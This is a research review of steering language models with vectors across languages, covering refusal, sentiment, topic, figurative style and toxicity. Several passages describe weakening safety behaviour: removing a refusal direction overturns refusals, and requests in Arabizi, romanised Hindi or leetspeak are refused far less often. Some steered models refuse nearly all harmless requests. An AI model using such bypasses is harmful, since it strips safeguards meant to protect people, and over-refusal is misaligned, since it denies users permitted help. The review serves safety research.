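With α set to 6, steering adds 4 to a request that starts with a component of 2 and nothing to one that starts at 8. In principle this suits low-resource languages, because it adds more to requests that start lower.

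Faruna tested the method on 100 harmful requests in each language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones. The table gives the rises in percentage points, using the listed strength that raised refusals most for each pair.

| Model | Language | Rise in refusals of harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yoruba | 100 | not measured |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Igala | 100 | not measured |
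| Mistral 7B | Igala | 75 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hausa | 51 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Igala | 49 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Igbo | 38 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yoruba | 35 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Igala | 81 | 100% |

Steering worked most cleanly in Igala on Mistral. On Llama 3 8B, the steered model refused every harmless request in Igala and 96% to 100% of them in the other languages. According to the abstract, refusals of harmless requests on Qwen stayed below 8%, but the table shows higher rates for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo at the steering strengths that restored the most refusals.

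The 70-billion-parameter model has the most impressive results, but they are also the least well checked. Steering changed its next-token probabilities on harmless text by more than the paper's own limit (KL divergences of 2.6 for Igala and 3.5 for Yoruba, against a limit of 2.5), although Faruna argues that they hardly changed. The model may well have been refusing harmless requests too. Steering also lowered Mistral's score on the MMLU exam by nearly a full point, more than the 0.35-point maximum given in the abstract.

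An annotator read 128 of the replies and found that most of the supposed refusals from the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models only expressed uncertainty about the language. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, 92% of the supposed refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine.

To keep Llama 3 8B from refusing harmless requests, Faruna replaced the vector with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Refusals rose by 70 points in Igbo and 53 in Hausa, but by only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna again inferred the effect on harmless requests from the change in next-token probabilities rather than counting refusals.

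### The failure in Arabic

Faruna reports that the English vector failed in Arabic on all four models. Refusals fell by 20 points on Llama 3.1 70B and by 10 on Qwen2.5 7B. The paper attributes this to a "geometric mismatch" between Arabic and English and warns developers not to use the method in Arabic.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also steered Qwen2.5 7B. When they removed the English refusal direction, the model complied with harmful requests in Arabic. Yoruba was the only language they singled out as resistant to adding the direction.

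The evidence for a mismatch is weak. Faruna compares the average activation on harmful English prompts with the average in each other language, and reports 1 minus their cosine similarity. By this measure Yoruba (0.95) is farther from English than Arabic (0.90), yet Faruna counts Yoruba among the successes. The measure also doesn't subtract the average activation on harmless prompts, so it reflects every difference between two languages, not just differences in refusal.

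A more direct test suggests that refusal directions do transfer between languages. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) computed refusal directions from English, Arabic and Hindi and removed each while models answered in the other languages. On Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, this overturned between 33% and 92% of refusals, while removing random directions overturned none.

Steering may have failed to increase refusals in Arabic because Llama 3 already refused 80% to 90% of the Arabic requests. Faruna rejects this explanation because steering also failed on Qwen, which refused only 11% without steering. But that 11% is suspicious, because Wang and colleagues measured an Arabic refusal rate of about 84% on the same Qwen model, and Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5%. Different prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

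Faruna's generation settings may partly explain this result, since they include a repetition penalty of 2.5, where 1 means no penalty. A penalty this strong can damage text, especially if the model builds words from small pieces that it has to reuse. The method of counting refusals could also have missed Arabic ones.

The choice of layer may also help explain the Qwen results. Faruna steered at layer 26 of 28, while Aziz and colleagues found that removal was most effective at layer 15 of that model. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) also found that an earlier layer worked better in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for Indian languages. Adding a harmfulness vector at layer 8 made the model refuse 93% of the harmful requests it had been answering, compared with 29% at layer 14. However, a late layer can't be the full explanation, because steering at layer 26 raised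 refusals in Igala by 49 points.

Some of the figures can't be right as reported. For Llama 3 8B, an appendix lists refusal rates rising by 21 points from 90% in Arabic and by 80 points from 30% in Igbo, which would put both above 100%.

The most likely explanation is therefore a fault in the experiment rather than a property of Arabic. Repeating the Qwen test at layer 15 without the repetition penalty would largely settle the question.

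### Does the alphabet matter?

In the results so far, a language's script doesn't predict how well the English refusal vector works. Russian, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but the vector works very well in the first two and only partly in the others. It works well in Thai, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, even though their scripts look nothing like English, but badly in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet.

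Unsteered refusal rates show no pattern either. On Qwen2.5 7B, Aziz and colleagues measured 81.5% in Thai, 76.6% in Greek and 69.6% in Hebrew, but 22.9% in Swahili, which uses Latin letters.

The alphabet may still matter indirectly. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Persian uses the Arabic script. Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen2.5 14B refused 8% in Tajik. Persian has far more text on the web, and Tajik's different script may prevent a model from applying what it learned from that text. Belarusian shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with Russian, so a model may more easily apply what it learned from Russian text. This explanation is conjecture, but a researcher could test it by rewriting the Tajik prompts in Persian script.

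### Changing only the script

Bin Safi tested refusal of requests in Arabic and Hindi, each written in its usual script and in Latin letters. The Latin versions used Arabizi, an informal spelling that many Arabic speakers use online, and ITRANS, a fixed scheme for Hindi. Across ten models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the average refusal rate fell from 93% in Arabic script to 25% in Arabizi, and from 92.5% in Devanagari to 32% in ITRANS.

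The models mostly didn't comply, although this looks like a collapse of safety. In Arabizi, 64% of the replies were unrelated to the request. No model gave specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of its replies to the rewritten requests. Counting only refusals would have classed all the irrelevant replies as compliance.

The refusal direction computed from Arabic script also worked fairly well on Arabizi. Bin Safi tested it on Arabizi requests that a model had understood and refused. Removing the direction overturned all 17 refusals on Gemma 2 9B, 72% of 29 on Gemma 3 1B and 45% of 38 on Gemma 3 27B. Removing a random direction overturned none. The other seven models had refused too few Arabizi requests to test.

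The one clear exception was English written in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. Two models that read leetspeak well mostly kept refusing after Bin Safi removed the English refusal direction. The removal eliminated 29% of 41 refusals on Gemma 2 9B and none of 46 on Llama 3.2 3B, although it overturned 22% to 30% of the Llama model's refusals in ordinary English. Bin Safi suggests that the leetspeak refusals rely on something the single direction doesn't capture. If so, a steering vector may fail on unusual spelling even when the model can read it.

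Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) help explain why script usually matters so little to steering. In *The Latin Substrate*, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in native and Latin script. The two versions became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers, while refusal vectors for this model come from around layers 10 to 12 of 32.

Romanised text is an imperfect test of script's effect because a model has usually seen less of it than of the native script. Serbian is a fairer test because its speakers use Cyrillic and Latin letters interchangeably. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found substantial overlap in the internal features that the same content activates in different scripts and languages. However, features automatically labelled with a meaning failed to activate on that meaning more often in Cyrillic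 than in Latin Serbian. Script therefore seems to have a small effect of its own, which should concern anyone who steers with a single feature chosen from English text.

### Tokenisation or competence?

A tokeniser built mostly from English text tends to split words in other languages into many short pieces. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, points to tokenisation as one reason refusal fails in them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested a related measure, bytes per character, across seven languages and found almost no correlation with how often models accepted harmful requests (r = −0.16). Igbo needs only 1.14 bytes per character, close to English, but had one of the largest safety gaps.

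That makes tokenisation less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out. Bytes per character is a property of the writing system and a weak indicator of how many tokens a word becomes. With only seven languages, a moderate correlation could also go undetected.

The model's competence in the language is a better-supported explanation. Across Bin Safi's ten models, those that more often responded relevantly to harmless Arabizi requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones (r = 0.96). Being able to identify a request's meaning when asked is not enough, since Qwen3 4B picked the correct meaning of Arabizi requests from four similar options 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of them. Asking models to convert a request to its usual script before answering raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. On Gemma 3 4B, refusals of Hindi requests in ITRANS rose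 from 34% to 86%.

A model that is poor at a language can also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. A refusal vector computed from those prompts would have little to do with safety.

A language's resource level matters mainly as a rough guide to how competent models are in it. Average refusal rates fall as a language's share of the web falls, but models differ greatly in the same language. In Swahili, Qwen2.5 7B refused 23% of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B 39% and Gemma 2 9B 86%. Those differences must come from how developers built and trained the models.

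Measurement is also less reliable in these languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, warns that low-quality text can be mistaken for a refusal, making a model look safer than it is. Even Gemma's refusal rate in Yoruba before steering is uncertain. Wang and colleagues translated the replies, classified them with WildGuard, and got 43%. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge untranslated replies to the same set of prompts and got 67%.

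## Do directions for sentiment, topic and style transfer?

Vectors for topic and figurative style transfer between languages. For example, adding a vector computed from Chinese metaphors makes a model write more metaphors in English. The effects are usually much smaller than that of the refusal direction. There is less evidence that sentiment vectors transfer, and steering towards sarcasm often fails even within one language.

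### "Good" minus "Bad"

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, repeated Turner and colleagues' sentiment experiment, this time on Spanish and Chinese texts. They subtracted Llama 3's activations on "Bad" from those on "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the difference by five, and added it at the start of the text the model was continuing. They made a Spanish vector in the same way from "Bueno" and "Malo", and a Chinese vector from the matching Chinese words. The model continued 1,000 texts in each language, with the Chinese ones taken from Amazon reviews.

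The steering vectors came from a middle layer. The vectors that a model uses to convert its final activations into words are known to line up across languages, so steering with those might have worked only because "Good" and "Bueno" are translations of each other.

A classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation. The table gives the averages over ten runs, and a higher score is more positive.

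| Model and language | Unsteered | English vector, positive | Native vector, positive | English vector, negative | Native vector, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Llama 2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.227 | 0.359 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

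Wu and colleagues describe the English vector as consistently successful and about as effective as the native ones. It moved the average in the intended direction all eight times, which would be unlikely by chance, but most of the shifts are tiny. On Llama 3, all four are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The clearest effect is in Spanish on Llama 2, where the score fell from 0.144 to 0.097, about twice the standard deviation between runs. Positive steering with the English vector raised the score by 0.005 or less in three of the four cases.

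The largest shift in the table, to 0.359, came from the native Chinese vector, but it is misleading. Average perplexity, which rises when text becomes garbled, jumped from about 15 to 546 in those runs. The English vector left perplexity close to its starting level. The experiment didn't test a random vector, so we can't tell how far an arbitrary disturbance would have shifted the classifier's output.

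### Newer work on emotion

Two papers steered emotions in several languages. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used features from sparse autoencoders to change the emotional tone of answers from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with examples in English and Chinese. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) trained its steering and reports that accuracy after steering typically exceeded 85%, measured on the emotion in the model's internal representations rather than the tone of its writing. Results were especially strong in French, German and Italian, and many emotions were also steerable in Hindi. Steering emotion in several languages is easier, though, than making a vector from English work in the others.

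*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether vectors that help a model recognise emotion transfer between languages. These function vectors come from selected attention heads while a model reads worked examples of a task, and adding one later helps the model do the task without the examples. Vectors from one language substantially improved emotion recognition in others, and on Qwen3-8B the vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian largely overlapped. The vectors make the model better at labelling a message as angry, but they don't necessarily make its own writing angrier.

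Directions for positive and negative emotion may overlap less across languages. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) computed them from nine emotional stories and found a cosine similarity of 0.47 between English and Spanish but only 0.16 between English and French. With only nine stories, much of the disagreement could be noise.

### Steering towards a word

English vectors did best in a test of whether steering could make a model produce a particular word. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) chose 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics". They collected ten sentences containing each word and ten unfinished prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They computed a topic vector from the sentences in one language and added it while a model completed prompts in another. They also added a second vector, at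 twice the weight, to keep the output in the intended language.

Steering counted as a success if the completed sentence contained the target word and was free of stuttering and incoherence. On the four models tested, which had 27 billion to 141 billion parameters, topic vectors from English generally worked better than those from the output language. For example, a Dutch sentence about animals was easier to produce with a vector from English sentences than with one from Dutch sentences.

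This way of scoring gives a clear yes or no, but it is narrow. A sentence about lions and zebras fails if it never uses the word "animal", while a sentence that uses it for no good reason passes. Some words are also spelled the same in English and Dutch or French, though not in Mandarin, so a vector that pushed the model towards the English word "water" would succeed in Dutch too. Schut and colleagues count 14 of the words as shared between English and Dutch, and about 16 between English and French.

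English also had an advantage. Llama 3.1 70B splits the English words into 1.4 tokens on average and the German, Dutch and French ones into two or more, which may make the vectors for those languages noisier. Dutch and Mandarin are not among the eight languages the paper lists for Llama's training. A native vector can work less well than the English one because the model is worse at handling the native text, as with refusal in Bashkir.

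Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in a space close to English, because otherwise vectors from every language should work equally well. German and Thai vectors for refusal did work about as well as English ones, but the English vectors had little room to do better.

The success rates are for the best layers, so a developer who must choose a layer in advance may do worse. Steering worked at between 20% and 40% of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

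### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Figurative language is a harder test, because idioms rarely translate directly. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They found no suitable sarcasm data for Spanish or German, which left 22 combinations of language and category.

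For each combination, they took up to 500 human-labelled figurative texts and an equal number of plain image captions in the same language, and computed the difference in means. They then gave four models (Qwen3 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B) 500 new captions per language and an instruction to continue the sentence, with no mention of style. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

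In one example, Qwen3-8B continued an English caption about a house interior with a plain description of a well-lit room. With the German metaphor vector, it wrote that the kitchen becomes "the heart of the home".

Across 408 comparisons, vectors from another language raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rise was statistically significant in 233 comparisons, and the share fell significantly in six.

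| Category | Unsteered | Vector from another language | Comparisons with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 of 48 |

Metaphor accounts for about 60% of the total gain. Failure to transfer only partly explains the poor result for sarcasm, since even native sarcasm vectors had a significant effect in just 6 of 16 cases.

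Asking for the figure of speech works far better than steering with vectors from other languages. With an explicit instruction and no steering, Qwen3-8B produced it in 51% of continuations and Ministral in 87%. The vectors reached only 20% and 26%, respectively.

### Good sources and responsive targets

A language can supply effective vectors and still respond poorly to steering. The table shows the average gain in percentage points when each language was the source of the vector and when it was the target. It covers metaphor, idiom and irony, the categories available in all six languages.

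| Language | Qwen3-8B, as source | Qwen3-8B, as target | Ministral, as source | Ministral, as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

On Qwen3-8B, Bengali was the best source and the worst target, while German was the worst source and the second-best target, after English. English was one of the weakest sources on that model and the weakest on both Ministral and Qwen3-32B. So English's advantage in steering towards a word doesn't extend to figurative language.

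Part of the contrast comes from how the averages are computed. Bengali's average as a source excludes Bengali as a target, which hardly responds to steering, while every other source's average includes it. If source and target effects are additive, correcting for this reduces Bengali's lead over English on Qwen3-8B from about 15 points to about 12.

The rest of Bengali's weakness as a target probably comes from the model's limited ability to write Bengali. On Qwen3-8B, even the native vectors raised the rate of figurative language only from 1.1% to 2.9%. When asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one 21% of the time. Ministral, which also responded better to steering, did so 61% of the time.

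Refusal vectors from Bashkir and Tajik were poor sources because the model rarely refused anything in those languages. A metaphor vector doesn't have this problem because people wrote the examples. The model only has to represent the difference between metaphorical and literal Bengali as it reads, so it doesn't need to write good metaphors.

### Vectors pooled from several languages

Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors for a category from all the languages except the target. They compared this pooled vector with the native one, and then removed the component that the two shared:

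r = v̂ − (v̂ᵀp̂)p̂

Here v̂ is the native vector and p̂ is the pooled vector, both of length 1. The remainder r is the part of v̂ perpendicular to p̂. It was rescaled to length 1 and used for steering at the usual strength.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's continuations that contained the intended figure of speech, averaged over the categories available in each language.

| Target | Unsteered | Random vector | Native vector | One other language | Pooled vector | Remainder |
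|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Across the four models, the pooled vector matched or beat the native one in 15 of 24 averages. It was the best option in English, Spanish and German on every model. Averaging probably cancels some quirks of each language's dataset.

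Removing the shared component weakened the native vector in all 24 averages. In English and Spanish on Qwen3-8B, what was left did worse than no steering, so the useful part of those vectors was the part shared with other languages.

The results for Italian and Chinese are different. The Italian remainder kept most of the native vector's effect, nearly all of it from metaphor. There, the remainder raised the rate by 48 points, compared with 56 for the full native vector. Much of what makes the Italian metaphor vector work must therefore be specific to Italian or to the Italian texts used to make it.

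However, rescaling makes the remainder look more important than it was in the original vector. If the native and pooled vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the remainder would have a length of 0.6, and rescaling it back to 1 would make it two-thirds stronger.

### Metaphor, or anything but a caption?

The literal examples were all image captions, while some of the figurative ones were tweets and social media comments, so a difference in means would capture genre as well as the figure of speech. A vector that only steered the model away from caption-like prose might produce more metaphors as a side effect.

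Liu and colleagues checked this by pooling vectors from the wrong categories, such as idiom, irony and sarcasm when the goal was metaphor. In English and Chinese, the correct pooled vector raised the average rate from 16.1% to 25.3%, and the wrong one raised it to 22.8%. The wrong vector therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain without any examples of the intended category. On Llama and Ministral, the two vectors worked about equally well. Much of what transfers must be a general push towards expressive writing.

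The evidence that content matters too is better for metaphor. In a small trial on Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues made vectors from 50 pairs of sentences in each language, one metaphorical and one literal. The sentences in a pair had nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally", so their genre could hardly differ. The English vector raised the share of Chinese continuations with a metaphor from 49% to 83%, and the Chinese vector raised the English share from 30% to 83%. The vectors made with captions reached 77% and 84% on the same prompts, so the effect on metaphor doesn't depend on the difference in genre, although each figure comes from only 100 prompts.

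### Style in answers to questions

In *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, Leino and Karlgren (2025) tested whether style vectors from English also work in Finnish. They used Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on both languages. They took 157 informal snippets from English podcast transcripts and had a second model, Mistral Large 2, rewrite each one in a formal style and in an exaggeratedly jolly one. They used the differences between these versions to get vectors for conversational and jolly writing.

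They added the vectors while Poro answered questions from TruthfulQA, which are written to invite common misconceptions. After each addition, they rescaled the activation to its original length, which limits how far steering can move the model from its normal state. They then used Mistral Large 2 to compare each steered answer with the unsteered one and pick the one closer to the intended style, or mark a tie.

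Leino and Karlgren conclude that the vectors can control style across languages and that the results depend on design choices. The comparison shows which answer is jollier but not by how much, so a slight change counts the same as a large one. Mistral also both wrote the jolly examples and judged the answers, so a vector could score well by producing answers that Mistral rates as jolly but a Finnish reader may not.

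### Why style is harder to interpret than refusal

Sarcasm rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, and the judge's errors could easily be as large as that effect. Judge error is less of a concern for refusal, because removing the refusal direction can raise compliance from 2% to around 90%, and a judge that misreads one reply in 20 can't produce a change that large. The judge, DeepSeek, agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese continuations, but it was less accurate on labelled examples in Bengali than in the other languages, especially for metaphor.

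Incoherent text can also be mistaken for figurative text. On Qwen3-8B, vectors from other languages raised the share of mostly or wholly incoherent continuations from 1.5% to 20.9%. The average gain was still 9.4 points, down from 11.4, when counting only continuations that were at least partly coherent. Native vectors reduced coherence by about as much, so the incoherence isn't specific to transfer.

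Doubling the steering strength weakened the effect in an English test on Qwen3-8B. At the standard strength, 65% of continuations contained a metaphor, compared with 35% without steering. At double the strength, the rate fell to 45.5%, and 70% of all continuations were incoherent.

It is also unclear what full success would be for style. The normalised effect treats 100% as the goal. This suits a safeguard, which should make a model refuse every harmful request, but it makes less sense for style, because text with a metaphor in every sentence would be tiresome. It is better to compare against the rate the model reaches when explicitly asked for the style, because that rate reflects what the model can do in that language.

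The studies of sentiment, topic words and figurative language all added vectors, whereas the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism for refusal came from removing them. We know that adding a Chinese metaphor vector can produce metaphors in English, but not that the model relies on the same direction when it writes metaphors without steering. Qwen3-8B used a metaphor in 52% of its unsteered Chinese continuations, so researchers could test this by removing the English metaphor vector and checking whether that share falls.

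## Does reducing toxicity with English data reduce it in other languages?

Training a model on English examples can make its writing much less toxic in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported this for 17 languages. Its main result comes from changing a model's weights, so it doesn't show whether an English steering vector would do the same. The paper also describes a smaller experiment on activations, which is still the closest thing to a test of English toxicity steering in other languages.

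Toxic text here means insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and other rude writing. Producing it differs from complying with harmful requests, since a model can give dangerous instructions politely. Earlier studies had found that training a model in English to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly to other languages. Li and colleagues present toxicity as a case where English training carries over better.

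### Tuning the weights

Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one.

They then tested the models on RTP-LX, a benchmark with about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out toxic text. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (using a cutoff of 0.5) and the average score of all continuations.

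| Model | Prompts with toxic output, before | After | Average score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

English is one of the 17 languages, but it can't explain drops this large on its own. Even a drop from 100% to zero in English would lower the average by only 6 points.

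Toxicity fell less in the larger models, those with 7 billion or more parameters, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted less than 2% of the parameters to save computing power. When they trained the small BLOOM model the same way, it also stayed more toxic than after full training.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the training on four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two Aya models). Toxicity fell in all four, both in English and in the other languages. But Llama 3.1 also answered more often in the wrong language. For example, it continued a toxic German prompt with harmless English text. The researchers scored only continuations in the prompt's language, so switching to English doesn't explain the lower scores. The Aya models kept to the right language but wrote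 less fluently.

The type of training matters a great deal. When Neplenbroek and colleagues simply trained the models to imitate non-toxic English text, toxicity went up. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, also used imitation, with 300 neutral sentences from one language at a time. The average toxicity of Aya Expanse 8B, which started at 23 on a 100-point scale, rose by 2 points after training on English. It fell by 10.4 points after training on Spanish and by 9.3 after training on German. (The paper's text credits English with an improvement of 2.34 points, but in its table that figure belongs to Arabic.)

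The English training also made the model slightly more toxic in English, so there was no improvement to transfer, and this result doesn't show that transfer from English fails. A model trained only on clean text may not learn what to avoid, whereas preference pairs contain both clean and toxic examples.

### Finding toxic value vectors

To find out why English training works in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT, the smallest of their models. The feed-forward part of each of its 24 layers contains 8,192 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector w, which is what it adds to the residual stream:

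a = σ(k · x)

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂w₈₁₉₂

Here x is the neuron's input, σ is a function that keeps large positive values and mostly suppresses negative ones, and a is the neuron's activation. A value vector has the same dimensions as a steering vector, and the model adds it to the residual stream whenever the neuron is active.

Li and colleagues searched for toxic value vectors in four steps:

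1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones. The probe's weights form a direction that points towards toxicity.
2. They ranked all 196,608 value vectors by their cosine similarity to that direction and kept the top 100.
3. They ran mGPT on English prompts from RTP-LX and kept the vectors whose neurons had a positive average activation over the next 20 tokens. This left 36.
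4. They multiplied each of the 36 by the matrix that mGPT uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The result shows which tokens the vector makes more likely.

The probe was 94% accurate, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so calling every comment harmless would score nearly as well. It still helped find vectors that promote words from many languages. One in layer 13 promotes "corrupt", "fraud" and "propaganda", along with the start of the Russian word for propaganda and the German word for politician. Another, in layer 3, promotes sexual terms in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian.

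Not all of the 36 vectors are clearly toxic. Li and colleagues found no toxic theme in several of them, including one that promotes single capital letters. They labelled another as sexual content, but many of its top tokens are ordinary words for women and girls in French, German, Dutch, Swedish and Russian. Others promote "gay" and "lesbian" alongside pornographic terms. Suppressing these vectors could make a model avoid writing about women or gay people, and the resulting drop in its toxicity score would be read as an improvement. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes this mixing of toxicity with identity as a general obstacle to steering.

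### Changing the activations

Li and colleagues then changed the activations of these neurons while mGPT was writing, without any training. They added an offset γ to each chosen neuron's activation, which changes the output of its layer by

γ × (sum of the chosen value vectors in that layer)

This is the same as steering by addition, with the sum of the value vectors as the steering vector. The main difference from the experiments in earlier sections is that it steers several layers at once.

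In a small demonstration, adding an offset of 5 to four neurons linked to sexual content made the model's continuations of "I want to" sexual in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Without the offset, the English continuation was "be a doctor" and the French one was about being a good man.

The main test applied negative offsets to all 36 neurons. The average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032. Preference tuning reduced the same model's toxicity by 77%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because mGPT always generated the most likely token in this test and sampled its tokens in the preference-tuning test.

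Li and colleagues used English text to determine both the probe and the choice of neurons, so the result is evidence that an intervention derived from English can reduce toxicity in other languages. But they didn't compare it with changing 36 random neurons, and they report no fluency scores for the steered text. Some of the fall in toxicity could therefore come from garbled text, which is rarely offensive. Garbling is a somewhat less likely explanation because positive offsets produced sexual sentences in four languages, which random damage would be unlikely to do. However, that demonstration consists of only a few examples, and mGPT is a very small model by today's standards.

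Before preference tuning, the same neurons were active after toxic prompts in many languages. After tuning on English alone, their average activation was lower in all 17 languages. Tuning therefore seems to reduce toxicity at least partly by making neurons that several languages share less active.

### Later work on activations

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered other languages with a toxicity vector or sparse-autoencoder feature taken from English alone. In a June 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues call the evaluation of such transfer "still nascent".

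The closest later experiment is in *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026). They selected neurons that are more active on "aggressive" text than on harmless text in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. When these neurons become too active during generation, the method scales them down and adds a difference-in-means vector that points towards harmless text. If that doesn't work within a set number of tokens, it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

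The method lowered a judge model's harm scores in all seven languages and in four others: Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Russian. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was about four times as large in Portuguese (0.21) as in Arabic (0.05). The reductions in the four other languages support the idea that languages share some of the relevant neurons, but the neurons came from seven languages, so the results don't test steering with English data alone. The aggressive texts also came from a collection of harmful requests rather than insults or profanity. The scores measure the effect of the whole method, including the fixed refusals, so they don't show how much the vector contributed.

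Other researchers have tested whether English features can detect toxicity in other languages. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared features across five languages and found that classifiers trained in the target language did best, while those transferred from English did moderately worse. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) picked the features of two Qwen3 models that were active more often on toxic English text than on clean text, then labelled a text in another language as toxic if any of those features was active. This worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 1.7-billion one.

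Steering might still work in Amharic even though detection is poor there. A method that scales down the English features, or acts only when they are active, would have little effect when they are inactive. Li and colleagues instead added a fixed negative offset, which changes the residual stream whether or not the neuron is active. This could reduce toxicity in Amharic if the later layers use the same direction.

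### Predicting the reduction in each language

English preference tuning reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others. On mGPT, expected maximum toxicity (the average score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt) fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

Li and colleagues found that they could partly predict these differences from how similarly the model represents English and the other language. To measure this similarity, they used 200 toxic prompts available in every language. For each Czech prompt, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar activations was its translation. The retrieval accuracy is the share of correct matches, averaged over the layers.

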